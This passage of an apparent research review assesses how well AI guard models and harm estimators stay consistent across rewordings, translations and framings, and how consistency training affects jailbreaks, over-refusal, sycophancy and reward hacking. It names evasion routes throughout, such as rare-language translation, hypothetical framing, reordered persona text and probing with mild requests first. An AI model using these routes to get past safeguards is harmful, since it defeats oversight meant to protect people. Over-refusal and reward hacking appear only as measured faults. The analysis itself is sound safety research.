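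That average weights the small unsafe group and the very large safe group equally. When Pinneri and Louizos split the replies at 50% instead, the flip rate on the safe side rose in five of the six models. The total number of flips may therefore have fallen much less than the average suggests, or may have risen. The skew-aware target also does not identify which wording was scored correctly. In the example above it would be 90%, because the rule treats the single low score as an outlier.

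The middle columns of the table give flip rates for replies first scored as confidently safe and then paraphrased in styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The last two columns give the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Guard model | Flips in unseen styles, before training | After training | Calibration error, before training | After training |
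|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 6% | 10% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 13% | 17% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 19% | 27% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 49% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | 4% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 12% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Before training, 6% to 49% of replies confidently labelled safe changed label when reworded in the unseen styles, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Good results on ordinary paraphrases are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be consistent on unusual wordings. Training lowered the rate of label changes for these safe replies in three models and raised it in the other three, but replies confidently labelled unsafe changed label less often in all six.

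Calibration improved in the four models that were badly calibrated at first and worsened in the two that were well calibrated. Pinneri and Louizos also tried an ordinary calibration method, which divides every log-odds by a constant. In ShieldGemma this cut the flip rate among middling scores from about 50% to 3%, but only by moving replies between score groups, without changing any verdicts. A harm estimator could similarly look more consistent without any real improvement, since halving all its log-odds would halve every gap between wordings.

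### The same request in five forms

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured refusals by giving five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, English mixed with Chinese phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They used another model to judge whether each reply gave useful help in causing the harm.

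No form was the most dangerous for every model. Only one of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a clear increase in harmful replies, for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. Yet for 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the original wording received a safe reply and at least one other form received a harmful one. Chance does not seem to explain this, because when the experimenters sent the original wording five times to two of the models, no request that had received a safe reply later received a harmful one. Rewording also caused needless refusals. For 6% to 18% of 250 harmless requests, the models answered the original wording but refused another form.

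The failures overlapped across forms more than chance would predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful replies to between 6.5% and 14.9% of the requests, depending on the form, and to 27.8% in at least one form. If the failures had been independent, about 42% of the requests would have drawn a harmful reply in at least one form. This supports the suspicion that 1,000 rewordings amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent attempts. However, three of the four rewordings came from the same translation software, which may have made them more alike than an attacker's would be.

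The judge found that hypothetical framing preserved the harmful intent of the request in only 82% of cases, compared with 92% to 94% for the other forms. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to 18.9% of the original requests and 6.8% of the hypothetical ones, but some of the hypothetical versions had become abstract questions. A tester who didn't check for this would wrongly count harmless replies to those questions as resistance to harmful requests.

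### Ten languages

Earlier studies found that models refuse less reliably in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese. The results were more mixed in a much larger experiment, reported by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 models with up to four sampling settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent each configuration 315 prompts in each of ten languages and collected ten replies to every prompt, about 1.9 million replies in all.

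A raw failure rate mixes up several causes, so they fitted a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For model j, prompt i and language L,

P(safe reply) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] ),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. Here θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language. On the other side, β is the difficulty of the prompt, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language. The multiplier α describes how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there.

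The term τ isolates changes in the result for a single request that the general effects of the model and the language don't explain. This kind of error matters most for a harm estimate. With α at its average of 2.72, a model whose robustness exceeds the difficulty by 1 replies safely 94% of the time. A τ of 0.46, the typical size, reduces this to 81%, making harmful replies about three times as common.

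English was the weakest language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok's 16 configurations come from only four models, so the 22 findings are not independent, but the result was similar with one configuration per model (six of 16) and on a second dataset (22 of 53). Grok gave harmful replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the language explains very little of this gap, because it affected only about 2% of the replies Zhang and colleagues checked. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Testers therefore can't assume that English is safe or that the rarest language is the weakest.

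Rare languages did make the models less predictable. The same prompt more often received a mixture of safe and harmful replies.

Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ. The rest was specific to individual prompts, so a general correction for a language such as Swahili would not remove it. Some of the largest values came from bad translations. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car became a question about how to warm one, so a model that answered it was not failing. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. Native speakers reviewed 30 of the most extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers.

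### Ratings of harm under different descriptions

The tests so far concern replies and refusals. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer in design to testing a harm estimate, because it asked models to rate how severe a news event was and how misleading its headline was, while changing only the headline. On a five-point scale, one change of headline raised the misleadingness rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points across four models. A consistent model can still change this rating, because it concerns the headline itself and some headlines are more misleading than others. A severity rating concerns the event, so it should change only to the extent that the headline is evidence about what happened. The experimenters also supplied the article, which makes the test stricter because the article describes the event far better than a headline does.

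Those headlines did not present the event as fiction or appeal to a professional role. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) has some evidence on fiction, from an experiment in which models wrote their own safety rules. One small Qwen model wrote a rule that treats a clearly fictional prompt as a reason to answer, while a somewhat larger one wrote that the model should refuse certain actions "even in a fictional context". Rules that closed such exceptions tended to go with better safety scores. Neither rule addresses whether the story would contain usable instructions, which a harm estimator would have to consider.

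The wording of the instructions to a judge can matter as much as the wording of the material it judges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one model equivalent instructions in different words. The model judged more replies harmful when the prompt called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when the prompt called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The wording that a guardrail's designers choose could make every estimate somewhat stricter or more lenient, though users could not exploit this.

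Raw agreement rates can also overstate how consistent a judge is across wordings. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge the safety of chatbot replies that the researchers had translated or rewritten in ten styles. On rewritten advice and decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, GPT-4o-mini gave matching verdicts 99% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had called nearly everything safe, and a judge that called 99% of replies safe at random would match itself 98% of the time. Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because the ten styles included stronger and weaker endorsements of the same conclusion, and readers may act differently on those.

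### Judging an action when only the request changes

Scientist AI would probably first be used to check the actions of other AI systems. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards on a similar task. Each guard read a user's request, the record of what an AI agent had done so far and the agent's next action, and decided whether to block that action. Across 1,220 steps, the experimenters reworded or translated the request and kept everything else the same. They also added a placebo that changed only the spacing, to measure how often verdicts changed when the wording did not.

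Rewording the request in English had little effect. In general-purpose models, it changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than the placebo did. Translating the request had more effect, especially into Swahili and Amharic, and changed up to 12% of a guard's verdicts. The four guards built specifically for this task were the most sensitive group, while the frontier models' verdicts barely changed. Medium-sized open models tended to block more harmless actions, and some small ones missed more attacks. One small model, with 9 billion parameters, caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks in Amharic than in English.

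These flip rates are far lower than those Pinneri and Louizos found for confidently unsafe replies, but the two experiments measured different things. This one kept the judged action fixed and counted each rewording separately, whereas Pinneri and Louizos counted a whole set as flipped if any rewording in it flipped. Some individual failures were also much larger than the average. Translating one request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish raised the share of steps that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

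Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most consistent guard, gave the same verdicts with the request removed as it did with the original request. It was also the most accurate, because on this benchmark the record of the agent's behaviour contained everything it needed. A harm estimator could not rely on this in general, because deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user asked for or a serious mistake, and the estimator needs the request to tell which.

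The error rates of these safeguards can't be used as estimates of the Predictor's error rates. A guard model scores a text, and rewording can make a text more hateful without making anyone more likely to get hurt. Guard models also usually use a 50% threshold, while a harm guardrail has to work at low probabilities. But the Predictor is likely to share their difficulty in recognising the same meaning in different words. Guards did worst with unfamiliar styles and rare languages, where semantic anchoring would also have the least data to work with. The steadiness of the frontier guards gives some hope that a more capable model would do better, but a Predictor would have to be steady while still using the request.

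## Experiments that train models to be consistent

A developer can train a model to behave the same way when someone changes an irrelevant part of a prompt, to give consistent probabilities for linked events, or to give probabilities close to the outcomes. LawZero's objective J combines these aims, because a Predictor that matched the posterior would be coherent and as accurate as its evidence allowed. Other experimenters have pursued the aims more separately, so their results give some idea of whether training for one also helps with the others.

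### Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant text

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models on pairs of prompts. Each pair had a clean prompt, which was a plain harmful request, and a wrapped prompt, which put the same request inside a jailbreak such as a role-play or a long list of innocent requests. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

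They compared two methods. Output-level training records the model's own reply to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same reply to the wrapped prompt. Activation-level training uses no replies and adjusts the model so that its internal activity on the wrapped prompt matches its activity on the clean one, over the text that both prompts end with. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

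| Test | Before training | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Replies to harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Replies to harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Output-level training stopped most of the jailbreaks, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak requests from 2% to about a quarter. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from consistency rather than general strictness. Every training example taught the model to refuse something it had previously answered. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would reduce the needless refusals, but they did not test this. Training Gemini on refusals from an older Gemini model also worked fairly well, cutting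 jailbreak success on ClearHarm to 11.2% while the model still answered 87.5% of the WildJailbreak requests. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on training the model to match its own responses.

A developer who trained a harm estimator this way would need both dangerous requests whose wording hides the risk and harmless requests whose wording makes them sound dangerous. Without the harmless ones, training could raise all the estimates, which would look like progress on paraphrase attacks.

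Training can also make a model give the same reply to two prompts without making it represent them as the same request. In one of the Gemma models, output-level training made the replies to clean and wrapped prompts more alike while the internal activity for the two moved further apart.

### Carrying over to new content and new pressures

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more internal targets and applied the methods to several other kinds of pressure on a model. One experiment gives an encouraging sign that the training generalizes to new content. If a prompt contains enough harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, a model may start to answer as Hitler. They trained Gemma 3 27B to answer as it would without such facts, using only facts about Hitler. After output-level training, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 personas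 they tested, including 43 that were not used in the training.

However, none of the methods worked when the biographical facts came after the question instead of before it. The training carried over to new people but not to a different order of the text, which anyone trying to get past a guardrail can easily change.

Training against one pressure sometimes made another worse. Gautam and colleagues trained the same Gemma model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, and jailbreak success rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training on jailbreaks more than halved a measure of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, but left jailbreak success almost unchanged at 51%. Irpan and colleagues had cut jailbreak success from 76.4% to 11.0% on a model of the same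 family and size, using the same output-level method and a test built from the same set of harmful requests. The reason for the gap is unclear, though Gautam and colleagues trained only small adapters added to the network and warn that full training might behave differently. Given this gap, a good result on one system is not strong evidence that the same method will work on another.

### When the consistent answer is wrong

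Both methods train the model to copy its own response to the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, examined what happens when that response is already bad. They trained open models to misbehave in several ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points.

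| Fault | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy does not contradict the earlier results. Irpan and colleagues started with models that mostly answered clean prompts correctly, while the sycophantic models often flattered the user even in the replies they were trained to copy. Ordinary chatbot training seems to protect against the increase. Averaged over the methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama models without chatbot training and hardly changed in those with it.

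Africa and Mani think consistency training removes erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Their evidence is that a small and a large model gave very different responses in the reward-hacking task but similar ones in the sycophancy task. This supports the claim only loosely, because it compares two models rather than one model under several wordings. Training models on their own ordinary answers, with no consistency step, also reduced reward hacking by about 7 points and did not increase sycophancy. Some of the benefit credited to consistency may therefore come from the extra training.

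A consistent error is also harder to notice. Suppose an answer has a true risk of 5%, and a predictor estimates it at 5% for one wording and 0.5% for four others. A tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the true risk, and a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks one wording in five. Now suppose a developer trains the predictor to give every wording the log-odds average of the five estimates, which is 0.8%. Paraphrase tests then no longer detect a problem, but the guardrail allows the answer for all five wordings. Only a record of outcomes could reveal the mistake, and for a rare harm there may be no such record. Pinneri and Louizos encountered a version of this problem when they trained guard models, because averaging the scores made the models too lenient.

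### Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set

Making the probabilities of logically related events consistent is easy if accuracy does not matter. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives an example in which a forecaster puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. A candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Projection replaces the forecasts with the consistent ones that have the smallest sum of squared changes, which in this case are 45% for both.

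Whether this helps depends on the correct probabilities. If they are 50% and 40%, both forecasts have improved. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and projection has made it less accurate.

Dragonevskiy extends a known theorem that guarantees projection reduces the total squared error over the linked questions, however they resolve. The election example shows how projection does this.

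| Outcome | Total squared error before | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| The candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| The candidate wins by less than 1%, or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guarantee covers only the total squared error. If the candidate loses, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.160 to 0.203. A guardrail acts only on the harm estimate, and projection can make that estimate less accurate while improving answers that the guardrail never uses.

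### A supervisor that reads the reasoning

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* investigates which of several conflicting forecasts deserves more trust. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote logically related questions: a negation, a chain of stricter and looser versions and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 searched the web and gave a forecast, with reasons, for each question separately. A smaller model, the supervisor, then read all the forecasts and reasons for a group of about seven questions and revised the forecasts. Its training gave roughly equal weight to squared error, violations of the coherence rules and distance from the original forecasts.

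On 1,587 later questions, the supervisor cut the three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and the squared error (the Brier score) by 9.3%. The table compares the supervisor with other methods by percentage change from the original forecasts. The table combines negations and sets of alternatives because the probabilities in both must sum to 1.

| Method | Squared error | Violations of sums | Violations of ordering |
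|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Supervisor trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Supervisor trained without the forecaster's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 with instructions to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

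The penalty made the forecasts more consistent but not more accurate, since the supervisor did just as well on squared error without it. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on reading the reasons. Projection and GPT-5.1 both made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but projection made them slightly more accurate and GPT-5.1 made them less accurate. The average of ten forecasts was less accurate than the supervisor, but chance could explain the difference.

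The remaining inconsistency is large for a guardrail. The sum of the probabilities for an event and its negation was typically off from 1 by about 22 percentage points before the revision and by about 7 points after it. An error of 7 points may be tolerable in an election forecast, but it is several times the limit for a guardrail that must withhold answers with a risk above 1%.

### Training for accuracy alone

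Developers would not need to penalize inconsistency if training for accuracy also made models coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer each one and state the probability that its answer was right. Training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. They then ran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks on the resulting model, OpenForecaster, using the score based on a trader's guaranteed profit.

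| Rule | Average score before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Entailment | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Total probability | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text reports a 44% overall improvement, but the detailed results support only 15%. The gain on paraphrases is modest. A forecaster that answers 50% to one wording and 36% to another would score 0.020.

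Training may have made negation worse because nearly all the questions asked for the probability of the model's own best guess, which gave it little practice in judging that something would not happen. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison involves only one trained model. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any design that relies on a good training target to produce coherence. A network partway through training on objective J could likewise get closer to the target overall while getting further from it on one kind of question.

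### Penalties based on Dutch books

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising incoherence directly. The penalty would be the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee against the model. A program would generate events with known logical links, ask the model about each one and calculate the profit by linear programming. It could also describe each event in several ways, so that disagreements between paraphrases added to the penalty. A second model could search for questions that the first handles badly. Andrews has not trained a model with this penalty, and warns that a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs.

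The proposal is part of a wider programme. According to Andrews, a 2026 position paper by Pres and colleagues, *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, argues that developers can express much of what they want from language models as requirements linking the answers to related inputs, and train for those requirements directly.

Andrews would test coherence only within a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is not clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. But a harm estimator has to give the same probabilities across roles, or a user could change the estimate by telling the system which expert to imitate.

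Dragonevskiy tested a related penalty on models of up to 7 billion parameters. During training, a trader bets against the model's answers, and the penalty equals the trader's profit. Before training, the trader could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same question in two formats. Training cut the profit from negations by a factor of about 100. The improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern not used in training and, less completely, to a new way of phrasing negations.

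However, half of the runs produced models whose answers were coherent but uninformative, like those of a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. Adding a calibration term prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task. When a separate experiment removed the trader but kept the calibration term, the model's answers to different formats no longer came closer together, so good calibration was not enough to make the answers robust to wording.

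The method worked less well on the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. Incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model was nearly certain of its answers on most questions, and Dragonevskiy attributes part of the coherence to this overconfidence. A harm estimator that confidently rated every risk as tiny would look just as coherent, but a guardrail that used it would never block anything.

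### Small probabilities and chosen wordings

The supervisor cut the average squared error for negations by 89%, which reduces the typical error by about two thirds. If training did the same for rewording noise in the log-odds of harm estimates, it would lower a standard deviation of 0.7 to about 0.23. In the earlier calculation, that would be enough to stop almost any user who tries 1,000 random wordings.

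There are several reasons to doubt that it would carry over. One is that these penalties mostly use absolute differences in probability, so, like the consistency scores described earlier, they give little weight to disagreements about rare events. With a squared penalty, closing a gap between 50% and 40% reduces the penalty more than 100 times as much as closing one between 1% and 0.1%.

Projection has a similar weakness with rare events. Suppose a predictor gives a harm a probability of 0.1% and its negation 95%. The two sum to 95.1%, so projection adds 2.45 percentage points to each, and the harm estimate becomes 2.55%, more than 25 times the original. The estimate for the negation implies a 5% risk of harm, and averaging this with 0.1% in log-odds gives 0.7%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would therefore withhold the answer under projection and release it under log-odds averaging. Both methods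 give coherent estimates, so coherence alone is no reason to prefer either. A developer should at least measure the conflict in log-odds, and would need a record of outcomes to decide which estimate to trust.

It is also uncertain whether the gains from training extend to kinds of question that training did not cover. The supervisor was tested on the same three kinds of link it was trained on, and none of them was a paraphrase. Dragonevskiy's results on new patterns are more encouraging, though they come from fairly small models. The persona experiment and OpenForecaster both show that a model can improve on most variations but fail on one that looks just as simple.

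Deliberately chosen wordings are harder still. Irpan and colleagues tested prepared jailbreaks, some of which had appeared in the model's training, and did not let an attacker search for new ones. Even at a success rate of 2.9%, a user would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 24 attempts if the attempts were independent, which they probably would not be. Penalties that include an opponent come closer to this situation, but Dragonevskiy's trader bets on statements whose logical links are already known, while an attacker can invent a euphemism with no known links to other statements. Training against a model that writes new wordings and checks that they keep the same meaning would be a more relevant test.

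### Reconciling the answers to a single request

A guardrail could also reconcile estimates when it receives a request, without retraining the Predictor. It handles one request at a time, but it could generate linked questions from that request, much as the supervisor's were generated from a single original question. A model wrote the supervisor's questions, another model checked them, and the experimenters found no errors in the 150 approved groups they reviewed. The guardrail could get probabilities for the harmful event H, its negation and several stricter and looser versions, then reconcile them before applying the threshold. With about seven questions each for release and abstention, this would take about 14 estimates per request, plus the computation needed to write and check the questions.

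This would make the estimates consistent within one request, but not across requests. Suppose a plain wording of a request produces estimates that all imply a risk of about 2%, and a roundabout wording produces estimates that all imply about 0.6%. Each group is coherent, so there is nothing to reconcile within it, but a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the plain request and allow the roundabout one. The linked questions about H are asked with the user's wording still in the context, so any misunderstanding it causes carries over to them.

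The guardrail would also have to reword the request and combine the estimates across the versions, which would not correct a misreading that all the versions share. The supervisor's strength was comparing the reasons behind conflicting forecasts, but the guardrail's estimates would conflict only if at least one version made the danger clear.

A guardrail could also keep a record of earlier requests. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* suggests, as future work, looking up related forecasts at answer time. If the guardrail found an earlier, plainly worded version of a roundabout request, it could detect that the two estimates disagree. But to find that version, it must recognise that the two requests mean the same thing, and a guardrail that could do this reliably would need the record less. An attacker could also submit mild versions first, hoping their low estimates would lower the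 estimate for the real request.
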